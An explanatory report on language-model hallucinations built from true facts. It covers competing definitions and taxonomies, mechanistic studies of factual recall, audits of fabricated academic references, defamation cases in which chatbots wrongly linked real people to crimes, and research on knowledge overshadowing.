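# False claims that language models build from true facts

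## What is a false claim made from true facts?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer questions fluently, but some of their answers are wrong. When a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, researchers call the statement a *hallucination*.

Some hallucinations name a book, court case or person that does not exist. Others name only real things but connect them wrongly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example about Barack Obama. Two facts about him, each written as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, are (Barack Obama, born in, Honolulu) and (Barack Obama, associated with, Chicago), the city where he worked as a community organiser, taught law and entered politics. Replacing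 Honolulu with Chicago in the first triple gives (Barack Obama, born in, Chicago), which is false although nothing in it is made up. In this report, a *recombined claim* is a false claim like this one, whose parts each come from a true fact but are joined by a relation that does not hold between them.

Suppose a model writes that Obama learned his prose style from the Honolulu novelist Ilima Castellane-Roe. No such novelist exists, so this is an *invented claim*, one that contains a nonexistent person, work, event or other element. A search for her name finds nothing, which is already a warning, whereas a search for Obama and Chicago finds thousands of pages, nearly all of them accurate.

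### Forms of recombination

A model can take a true fact about one person or thing and attach it to another. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. Edison was an inventor, but Alexander Graham Bell invented the first practical telephone.

A language model can also combine facts about two people who share a name. Michael Jordan won six championships with the Chicago Bulls, and Michael I. Jordan is a well-known machine learning researcher from Berkeley. A short biography that mixes their careers would describe no real person, even if every line had a good source.

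Dates and places can be mismatched in much the same way. The Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so "the Berlin Wall fell in 1991" pairs a real event with the year of a different one. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) classifies the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016 as confusion about time. Bob Dylan won that year's prize, so the error could equally be described as moving an attribute from Dylan to Murakami. These forms overlap, so they are only a rough classification.

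Sometimes the misplaced fact was once true of the same subject. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which sorts hallucinations into eleven types and trains models to detect them, gives "Barcelona" as a wrong answer to the question of where Lionel Messi plays now. That answer was correct until 2021. A text can also mislead with only true events, by telling them in an order that suggests a causal link that didn't exist.

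### Real parts or stored facts?

So far the test for recombination has been whether the parts are real, but a plain guess can also have real parts. Alongside the Obama example, Cheang and colleagues give a prompt about someone obscure, "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model with no knowledge of her might complete with "Portland". Portland is a real city, and Johnston may well be a real person, since the subjects in their experiments come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Yet this answer looks like a guess, and few people would describe it as a mix-up of two facts.

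Almost any wrong answer to a question about a birthplace will name a real city where somebody was born, so there is nearly always a true triple from which the wrong object *could* have come. If that is enough to make an answer a recombination, then most wrong answers to short factual questions are recombinations, and the label no longer distinguishes one kind of wrong answer from another.

Tightening the test to require some true relation between the claim's subject and its object seems to make it too strict. The tighter test would accept the claim linking Obama to Chicago and presumably reject the one linking Johnston to Portland. But it would also reject the merged biography of the two Michael Jordans, because the basketball player's only connection to Berkeley's computer scientists is that he shares a name with one of them.

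The Obama and Johnston cases differ in where the error came from, which points to a different definition. The *surface definition* of a recombined claim is a false claim with only real parts. The *causal definition* is a false claim that a model produced by drawing on true facts it had stored. Anyone with a good encyclopedia can apply the surface definition to any text, but applying the causal definition requires examining the model's internals.

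Cheang and colleagues do this by running each question twice. In the second run, they block information from the subject's name from reaching the rest of the sentence, and they measure how much the model's probabilities for the next word shift. If the shift for a wrong answer is larger than the average shift for correct answers, they call the error an *associated hallucination*, a false answer that depends strongly on what the model has stored about the subject. If the shift is smaller, they call it an *unassociated hallucination*.

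This definition is workable but imprecise. The cut-off is an average, so many correct answers must also fall below it, and errors just above it differ very little from errors just below it. The test also measures dependence on the subject as a whole, so it cannot show whether the fact about Chicago in particular caused the error. Even a blind guess may depend partly on the name, since "Brenda Johnston" suggests an English-speaking country, which makes Portland a more likely guess than Osaka.

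Each definition covers cases that the other excludes. Johnston's Portland has only real parts but, on this analysis, no stored fact behind it. A model that credits a famous novelist with a book she never wrote may rely heavily on stored facts about her themes and usual style of title, and still produce an invented claim.

### How published taxonomies sort the error

Most published schemes classify false claims by their surface features, and they draw the lines in different places. Huang and colleagues divide factual errors into *factual contradiction*, which established facts refute, and *factual fabrication*, which can't be verified. This division differs from the one between recombined and invented claims, because their examples of fabrication include both. One is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Another is that the tower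 sparked the global green architecture movement. The tower and the movement are both real, and only the link between them is false.

Among contradictions, the same survey separates entity errors from relation errors. "Edison invented the telephone" is an entity error because it names the wrong inventor. "Edison invented the light bulb" is a relation error because he improved on earlier bulbs rather than inventing the first. The classification depends on which part of the claim one holds fixed. The same triple, "Obama was born in Chicago", has the wrong object if the question was about his birth and the wrong relation if it was about his link to Chicago.

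In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) had GPT-4 plant six types of error in its own answers, then hired five annotators in each of five languages to mark and label them. The annotators agreed more on whether a passage was wrong than on what type of error it contained. They marked 1,287 entity errors and 145 relation errors, and the ratio between the two was about three to one in Russian and about twenty-two to one in German. Some of that difference may come from what GPT-4 planted, and counts of planted errors are weak evidence of how often each type occurs naturally. Still, such a wide gap between languages gives reason to doubt that entity and relation errors can be reliably told apart.

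Xu and colleagues instead classify errors by the number of facts involved. A *factual recall error* gets one *atomic fact* wrong, meaning a short statement that carries one piece of information. A *factual inference error* involves several facts, and includes confusing people, periods or events and putting causes and effects in the wrong order. Neither category includes errors with made-up entities. The facts counted are those in the written sentence, not those that led to it, so an inference error is not the same as recombination, although the descriptions are similar. The Obama claim contains one atomic fact, so it is a recall error, even if the model produced it by mixing up two facts.

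They also have a type for borderline cases, *fictional attribution*, in which a text makes things up about real entities. In their example, Tsar Nicholas II holds secret negotiations with the British government over a new monarchy in Eastern Europe. All the entities are real, but the negotiations never happened. This is an invented claim if events count as elements, but not if only people, places and objects do.

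These types proved hard to distinguish. The researchers asked a model to write errors of each type, and when two annotators checked a sample, only 66% met the criteria for the requested type. The researchers also trained a detector and measured its F1 score, which combines how many errors it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. It scored 81 out of 100 on fabricated entities, 36 on recall errors and 27 on inference errors. It often passed recall and inference errors as correct, and it confused the two with each other. The test set had only 66 recall errors and 54 inference errors, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points or more.

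Three legal scholars, Li, Yi and Chen (2025), come closest to giving recombination its own category. In *Beyond Accuracy*, they extend the survey's scheme with *conflation of facts*, in which a model merges separate pieces of information so that they appear to belong together. They give no example, so it is difficult to tell where contradiction ends and conflation begins. They list misattribution separately, under errors of reference, although crediting a real quotation to the wrong real author has the same structure as conflation.

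*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *amalgamated hallucination* for false statements that a model makes by combining true ones. Suppose the training text teaches that conditions A and B together lead to C, and that A and D together lead to E. If A is common and B and D are easy to overlook, the model may answer from A alone, and so answer C when asked about A and D. The paper writes this as *p*(*y* | AB) ≃ *p*(*y* | A), which means that dropping B barely changes the probability of the answer. In the paper's example, a model asked for female researchers in deep learning names Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. Cossio uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which a model wrongly blends several facts or conditions that all appear in one prompt.

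Papers also define "confabulation" differently. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses it for invented institutions and mechanisms, and contrasts it with the *factual error within frame*, a wrong answer that shares its vocabulary and named entities with the right one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for an error that persists whatever one changes at the time of asking, and tentatively attributes such errors to a missing or unreachable memory. By that second definition, Johnston's Portland could be a confabulation even though nothing in it is invented.

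Applying the definitions to three of the claims above gives the following.

| Scheme | Obama, born in Chicago | Johnston, born in Portland | Eiffel Tower, killed off the Parisian tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Factual contradiction | Factual contradiction | Factual fabrication |
| Xu and colleagues | Factual recall error | Factual recall error | Fabricated entity |
| Cossio | Incorrect fact | Incorrect fact | Fabricated entity |
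| *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* | Factual error within frame | Factual error within frame | Confabulation |
| Li and colleagues | Contradiction, or perhaps conflation | Contradiction | Factual fabrication |
| Zhang and colleagues | Amalgamated, if "Obama" crowded out "born in" | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cheang and colleagues | Associated | Unassociated | Not covered |

Schemes based only on the text can pick out the tiger example but can't reliably distinguish the Obama example from the Johnston one. The two schemes that can do so both rely on a theory of how the error arose, so their results depend on how good that theory is.

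### How a model recalls a fact

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that represents it at that point. A layer updates the list by adding two things to it: information that a component called attention gathers from the token itself and those before it, and the output of a second component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. For token *i* at layer *ℓ*,

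x(*i*, *ℓ*) = x(*i*, *ℓ* − 1) + attention(*i*, *ℓ*) + MLP(*i*, *ℓ*).

After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

The standard account of what happens in between comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 factual prompts for each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and disabled parts of the computation to see what stopped working. They concluded that recall takes three steps.

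By the time a subject's name has passed through the early layers, the hidden state of its last token encodes many things about the subject. When the researchers translated such a state back into words, the one for Joe Montana produced "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers of both models, close to half of the top fifty words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early MLP components in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention.

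Middle layers carry the information to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Information about the relation ("was born in the city of") arrives before information about the subject. When the researchers blocked the last token's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

Upper layers then extract the answer, raising it above the many other attributes encoded in the subject's state. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, an attention update to the last token already had the final answer as its top word. Before extraction, the answer ranked, on average, only about thousandth among the words that the subject's state encoded.

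If the enriched state for Obama holds both Honolulu and Chicago, a recombined claim might arise when the last step extracts the wrong one. Geva and colleagues did not show this, because they kept only prompts that the models answered correctly. Cheang and colleagues used similar methods to study whether errors arise through the same process as correct answers.

Later work has complicated this account but not overturned it. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as canonical, and adds that several mechanisms contribute to recalling a fact at once and that their effects add up. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early MLP components played the expected role in GPT and LLaMA models, but that early attention components mattered more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Hochman,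 Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a name must pass through before a model can supply a given fact, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. The sets they found in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B usually had several layers, which often weren't consecutive, and most facts had at least one alternative set that worked as well. So a model doesn't keep the fact about Honolulu in any single layer.

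The refinement most relevant to recombination concerns facts that change over time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied prompts whose right answer depends on the year, such as which club Messi plays for. In four models, the date acted through two parallel channels, one that adjusted the subject's state to the year and one that went straight to the last token. In such cases, the model selects among several stored facts, each true at some time, so it can recall the wrong one even when it has also stored the right one.

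### Probes and AUROC

Because hidden states carry so much information, researchers have tried to use them to tell whether an answer is correct. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and returns a score. Researchers collect answers from a model, mark each as right or wrong, and train the probe on the corresponding hidden states. Then they test it on answers it has not seen. Cheang and colleagues, for instance, trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 hallucinated answers and tested on 200 of each.

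A common measure of a detector's performance is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random false item as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC requires no cut-off between "suspect" and "fine", which makes detectors easy to compare, but a good AUROC alone does not determine how many false alarms a user would get at a given cut-off.

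A probe's score also depends on which errors are in the test. With LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the last token scored 0.93 when all the false answers were unassociated hallucinations like Johnston's Portland, and 0.69 when all of them were associated ones like Obama's Chicago. A single figure for "hallucinations" averages over both kinds, in whatever proportion the testers collected them.

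## How common are such claims, and where have they caused trouble?

Nobody knows what share of chatbots' false statements are recombined claims. To find out, researchers would have to check every statement in a large sample of ordinary answers and decide for each false one whether its parts exist. The closest thing to such a count comes from scientific references. A reference lists who published a work, its title, and where and when it appeared, and anyone can check each detail against a catalogue.

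The distinction between recombined and invented claims also applies fairly well to references. A reference that gives a real title with the wrong authors is recombined, while one whose title belongs to no work is invented, even if its authors and journal are real.

### One hundred false references

GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted in 2025. Its software flagged references it could not find in databases or on the web. Its staff checked these by hand and confirmed 100 false references in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper before the conference accepted it.

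In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted these references into five categories, working alone from the text of each reference and GPTZero's notes on it. Ansari gave each reference a primary category, for the fault a reviewer would notice most easily, and a secondary one.

| Category | What is wrong with the reference | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Nothing in it matches a real work | 66 | 1 |
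| Partial attribute corruption | It mixes real and false details | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking | Its link or identifier works but leads to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | It contains unfilled template text, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | Its title suits the field but belongs to no work | 1 | 63 |

By primary category, outright invention was more than twice as common as mixing, and Ansari concludes that models usually make references up rather than garble real ones. The categories probably exaggerate the difference. A total fabrication is supposed to contain nothing real, but one of Ansari's examples, a paper called "Mineclip", has the real identifier of an unrelated paper. Of the 66 total fabrications, 50 have a plausible title as their secondary fault, which leaves up to 16 that could have a borrowed identifier.

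Ansari also reports that all 100 references combined several types of failure, and argues that this is how they got past the reviewers. A hurried reader might check only that the title sounds right, the link works or the names are familiar, and would then accept many of these references. That explanation seems plausible, but the 100% figure results largely from the procedure, which gave every reference a secondary category. The most common combination was an invented reference with a title that suits its field. This probably shouldn't count as two failures, since an invented reference needs some title.

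The 27 partly corrupted references are not all recombined claims either. One credits Mario Paolone and eight co-authors with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls". The nine did publish a paper together in 2020, but under a different title, so this is an invented claim with real names attached. Another cites a real paper, "MuSR", but omits two of its authors, adds a researcher who did not write it, and lists the wrong conference. This is a recombined claim, because the paper, the people and the conference all exist and only the combination is false. Ansari does not report how many of the 27 resemble each example.

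One false reference, to a computer vision paper called "Neuralrgb-d", looks wholly invented, but it had already appeared in the first version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the reference there and repeated it accurately, though the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it by hand.

### A smaller audit with different proportions

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the references in 50 survey papers about language models and found a very different mix. Only 13 of 9,012 checkable references (0.14%) were fabricated. Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls *chimeric*, meaning they combined plausible details, some from real publications, to describe a publication that doesn't exist. One gives the correct identifier for the well-known paper "Self-Refine" but adds "with GPT-4" to its title and lists invented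 authors.

About two thirds of İlter's fabrications were mixtures, whereas about two thirds of Ansari's were pure inventions. But İlter found only thirteen fabrications, and eleven of them came from two papers, so the proportion may mostly reflect how two groups of authors worked. An error in an earlier version of İlter's study is another reason for caution. That version put the share of untraceable references at 17%, but İlter withdrew the figure after finding that the software had misread text from PDF files and that none of the 939 references it had flagged was a fabrication.

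İlter also excluded from the count some errors that fit the surface definition of recombination better than the chimeric references do. In 30 cases, a paper cited a real work but gave the identifier of another real work. These mismatches outnumber the fabrications by more than two to one. Another reference credits a feature in *Nature* to "Jo, A.", apparently a garbled form of the name of its illustrator, Pawel Jońca. People and reference-management software make such mistakes too, so language models can't have produced all of them, but the mistakes have the same structure on the page whatever their source.

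### The audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checking 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched for each title in large catalogues, removed items that were not academic works, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

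Some references failed to match even before chatbots existed, because of formatting errors or gaps in the catalogues. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier failure rate as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in the four collections in 2025.

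The audit does not separate blended references from invented ones. It checks only titles, so a made-up title counts the same whether or not its supposed authors are real, and a real title with the wrong authors will normally pass as valid. No one could sort the 146,932 afterwards either, because that figure is a statistical excess rather than a count of identified references.

In the arXiv data, names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match a real researcher's profile, so made-up titles often came with made-up names. The names that did match tended to belong to prominent researchers, with 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. Many hallucinated references therefore credit a real researcher with a paper that doesn't exist.

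Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real paper for a claim it does not make is more common than the error they counted. This is much closer to recombination, since the paper exists and the claim may even be true, but the paper does not support the claim. A catalogue search will not reveal the error, because it only shows whether the paper exists.

False references have entered the published literature. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the published version. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that the number of papers with such references at computational linguistics conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

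Estimates of the overall rate vary widely with the method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the audit with a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated citations among about 97 million references in biomedical papers, or roughly one in 24,000. The rate for PubMed Central in the larger audit was one in 370. Part of the gap comes from timing, because Topaz and colleagues covered several years, while the higher figure is for a single month near the peak. They also checked only references with a standard identifier, which a made-up reference may well lack.

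### Tracing errors to the training text

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) studied why models make false claims. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks, from writing biographies to writing code. They split the roughly 150,000 answers into small units, such as a single fact or the name of a software package, and checked each one with automatic tools. For some of the false units, they then searched large collections of training text for an explanation and sorted the errors into three types.

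- In a *Type A* error, the correct fact was in the training text.
- In a *Type B* error, the training text contained the false claim, or a true one that the model took out of context.
- In a *Type C* error, the training text contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

An error can be both Type A and Type B, because a large collection of text may contain the truth and a falsehood about the same thing.

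In one case study relevant to recombined claims, researchers asked models whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The correct answer was always no, but models often said yes and named a senator. For the Llama models, the training text commonly included a Wikipedia article with that senator's real education. This makes these Type A errors, which did not happen simply because the facts were missing from the training text.

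Judged by their wording alone, these answers are recombined claims, each joining a real senator to a real college. But the Type A label shows only that the correct fact was available. Ravichander and colleagues did not test whether the models had learned it, or whether the false answer drew on a stored fact about someone else. The models may instead have taken the wrong college from the question, which named it.

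In another case study, researchers asked models to describe the "famous meeting" between two famous people whose lives did not overlap. They used 1,500 such pairs, including Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. GPT-4 almost never described a meeting, but Mistral 7B did about two thirds of the time. The researchers sampled 100 answers that described a meeting from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same training document. The false connection came from the prompt, not from a false story in the training text.

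When models wrote code that called for packages missing from the official Python index, many of the names looked invented. Yet between 38% and 72% of these names, depending on the model, appeared somewhere in the training text. Some belonged to a file in one programmer's own project, others to a discontinued package or to a function inside a different package. The models had used real names outside the settings where they worked. The counts were small, and the 72% figure represents 21 names out of 29.

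Of the eight models in the package study, only OLMo had a public record of its training data. For the Llama and GPT models, the researchers searched public collections that probably resemble the real training data, so a fact they didn't find could still have been in it. The newest models in the study date from 2024, and current models make fewer simple mistakes of this sort. The general finding that similar-looking errors have different sources depends less on the models' age.

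### False accusations against real people

Some of the worst documented harm has come from answers that wrongly describe real people as criminals. Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials for years, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the answers described him as a child molester, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler of widows. All three descriptions fitted defendants in cases he had covered. The crimes and his connection to the trials were real, but he had been involved only as a reporter. Futurism reported that Copilot also gave his correct address and phone number, and directions to his home.

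Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, suggests in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that a model trained on the many abuse and fraud articles with Bernklau's byline would learn to associate his name with the crimes. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody outside Microsoft could check which articles were in the training data. Copilot also uses web search, so the mix-up may have happened when the model processed his articles in the search results.

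James Keene's lawsuit against Google seems to involve a similar mistake. Keene went to prison for drug dealing and then helped the FBI by befriending a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, a story that became the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his amended complaint of October 2026. The complaint alleges that in 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its search results, described Keene as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and that in June 2026 one placed him in prison in Butner, North Carolina.

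Keene is free, but Hall is serving life without parole in Butner. If the complaint is accurate, Google's system probably gave Keene the sentence of Hall, who appears in the same story. A later Overview allegedly mixed true and false details in one sentence, stating that Keene was sentenced to ten years in 1996 for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". According to the complaint, he was never charged with a weapons offence. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, but no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Google has argued that its Overviews are starting points for research, not statements of fact.

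In a preliminary ruling, the Munich Regional Court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). An AI Overview had linked the publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies suspected of fraud.

The Norwegian case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen is different because the crime never happened. Holmen, who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he was a father from Trondheim who had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, in December 2020, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Trondheim is his home town, he does have three sons, and the age gap in the reply is close to the real gap between two of them. ChatGPT invented the deaths, the trial, the sentence and the national news coverage. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb (2025) complained to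 Norway's data protection authority on his behalf.

The accurate details made the story more threatening. Holmen told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that some people think "there is no smoke without fire". As with the answer that placed Brenda Johnston's birth in Portland, it's hard to tell whether the details came from stored facts or from guesses that suited a Norwegian name. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, and a guess about the number of someone's children will sometimes be right. noyb acknowledges that a newer version of ChatGPT, which can search the web, may be less likely to repeat the story.

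### How the definition changes the count

Four of the studies above differ in how they would treat the "MuSR" reference, which has a real title but the wrong authors and conference. Ansari counts it as partly corrupted. Zhao and colleagues would normally count it as valid because the title exists. İlter's procedure would probably pass it too, since it compared authors only when the title or identifier had failed to confirm a reference. Topaz and colleagues would have checked it only if it came with an identifier.

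Formal definitions differ as much. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify citations, labels any reference with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated, so it would include this one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, applies the label only when repeated searches find no matching publication, so it would probably leave this one out. Large audits are therefore most likely to miss references made entirely of real parts.

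Proportions measured in references may not hold for other kinds of answer. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) examined errors in the Arabic answers of a single model and classified 58.9% of them as factual contradictions and 11.1% as fabrications. The difference from the NeurIPS figures is not surprising, because a model can answer a question about a birthplace with the name of a real city, but has to produce a complete title when asked for a reference. But the contradiction category does not separate mix-ups between two stored facts from blind guesses. No general survey counts recombined claims separately. Cheang and colleagues found that the share of associated errors varies with how well known the subject is, so any overall share would also depend on which subjects people ask about.

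## Why does a model trained on true statements join them falsely?

When Llama models named the wrong college for US senators, their training text probably included an article that named the right one. Researchers have also produced recombined claims in models they trained only on consistent, error-free data, so a false claim doesn't need a false source. The best-developed explanation is *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a common fact suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its wording. Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2024. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues, largely the same team, tried to predict how often it happens.

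### How a common fact suppresses a rarer one

The 2025 paper opens with an example of a model naming Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea. The man, the profession and the country are all real, but Kim is a politician.

Overshadowing requires two groups of true statements. In the common group, many sentences begin "A famous … in North Korea is", with a word such as "leader" in the gap, and continue with Kim's name. In the rare group, a few sentences have "singer" in the gap and continue with a singer's name. Only one of the seven opening words differs between the groups.

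In the training text, nearly every sentence with the six shared words ends in Kim's name. Those words alone predict the ending well, and the word in the gap adds little, so the model learns to rely on the shared words. When someone later asks about a singer, the word "singer" barely changes the model's probabilities, and the model still answers with Kim's name.

The rarer fact may still appear often in the training text. Zhang and colleagues questioned OLMo and counted mentions in its public training text. Asked for outstanding male nurses, OLMo listed a woman and a footballer, although the text mentioned male nurses 5,124 times (against 112,177 mentions for the more common combination). Their example of OLMo including two men in a list of female AI scientists is less convincing, because they counted no mentions of female AI scientists, against 431 of male ones. If that count is right, the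 error looks more like missing knowledge than suppressed knowledge.

### Measuring the effect

The researchers compute two rates. The recall rate, RR, is the share of common-group questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate, HR, is the share of rare-group questions to which it gives the common group's answer. The *relative hallucination rate* is

R = HR / RR.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 common-group questions correctly and gives the common answer to 45 of 100 rare-group questions. Then R = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. Dividing by RR, which is 0.90 here, adjusts for models that haven't learned the common fact well and so have less opportunity to overuse it. R ignores other kinds of mistakes, so it would still be 0.5 if the model also gave unrelated wrong answers to another 20 rare-group questions.

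In 2024 the team fine-tuned five existing models, which means it trained them further on a small new dataset. The dataset described made-up events, such as a psychologist's groundbreaking research, and gave them random future dates so that the models couldn't have learned the answers in earlier training. It contained 10, 25, 50 or 100 common-group statements for every rare-group statement. The table gives R, in per cent, for questions about when an event happened. Model size is the number of parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

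| Model | Parameters | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 36.6 | 43.0 | 55.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 24.0 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 45.9 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 23.1 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 50.1 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 26.3 |

Every model did worse as the imbalance grew. The pattern was similar for questions about places, a person's gender and negated statements. Negation was especially hard for Llama-2, whose rate rose from 72.7% to 83.0%.

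Some of this data only loosely resembles the North Korea example. In a sample of location questions from the 2025 paper, five events have the answer "Dubai" and a sixth has the answer "Istanbul", but the six share little beyond the question itself. A model that answers "Dubai" every time has learned a default answer to one form of question, which is a weaker kind of mix-up than claiming that a politician had a singing career.

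### The log-linear law

For the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random strings of tokens. Such strings mean nothing, but they let the researchers control exactly how often each "fact" appeared and how much wording it shared with others. They varied three quantities:

- relative popularity, *P*, the number of common-group statements for each rare-group one, from 2 to 100;
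- relative length, *L*, the length of the shared and distinguishing parts together, divided by the length of the distinguishing part, from 1 to 100;
- model size, *S*, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

In the North Korea example *L* is (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

R(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*c), R(*L*) = β log(*L*/*L*c), R(*S*) = γ log(*S*/*S*c).

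Here α, β and γ set how steep each line is, and *P*c, *L*c and *S*c are the values at which the rate would be zero. Because the law uses logarithms, going from 10:1 to 100:1 should add as many percentage points as going from 1:1 to 10:1.

The earlier fine-tuning results fit this law only approximately. Llama-2's rate on event times rose by 24.8 points between 10:1 and 100:1. A logarithmic line through those two points gives 55.6% at 25:1 and 63.0% at 50:1, but the measured rates were 50.4% and 58.8%. The law must also break down at high ratios. In the 2024 tests on random strings, Llama-2's rate rose from 78.5% at 10:1 to 100% at 100:1. Continuing that line to 1,000:1 would put R well above 100%, which would mean the model gave the common answer more often to the wrong questions than to the right ones.

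The researchers tested the lines they had fitted to the random strings by using them to predict R for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by 8.0% on average, so for a true rate of 50% a typical prediction would be 46% or 54%. That is a good result for lines fitted to meaningless strings. But the team built both datasets to the same plan, with *P* and *L* known in advance. In real training text a fact can appear in many wordings, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot measure its popularity precisely. They therefore can't yet use the law to predict how often a commercial chatbot will make this mistake.

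The paper offers single examples for such chatbots. When the researchers told GPT-4o that a dead cat was placed in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely it was to be alive, the model correctly answered 0%. When they described the rest of the apparatus at length, it answered 50%, the usual answer for a cat that was alive at the start. The word "dead" was still there, but it made up a smaller part of the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan as the author of a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title, but Kaplan wrote a different, more famous paper on scaling laws.

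### How the effect arises during training

These results describe models after training. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tracked the effect during training, using a method they call PhantomCircuit. They trained four Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on random strings and measured overshadowing after every pass through the data.

In many runs the rate climbed to nearly 100% early on and later fell to zero. The researchers attribute this to the *loss*, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. At first the model gets everything wrong, and most of the loss comes from the common group because it has more statements. Training therefore improves the common answers first, and the model applies them to the rare group too. Once the model has learned the common group, the rare statements make up a growing share of the remaining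 loss, and training starts to correct the answers for the rare group.

The models changed internally during the recovery. Each layer has several attention *heads*, which can each focus on different words. As overshadowing declined, heads appeared that gave more than a fifth of their attention to the distinguishing token, and some of these disappeared when overshadowing increased. In one model, a head in layer 5 passed information about that token to the layer's MLP, and the right answer overtook the wrong one at that layer.

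Larger models began overshadowing earlier but also recovered faster. With more data at the same 5:1 ratio, recovery took longer because the model had more exceptions to learn. This slower recovery may explain why the problem persists in commercial models. The models in these experiments were trained on the same rare statements on every pass, but an ordinary training run may include a rare fact only a few times and end before the model has fully recovered. Huang and colleagues suggest something similar, though they did not test it on a large model.

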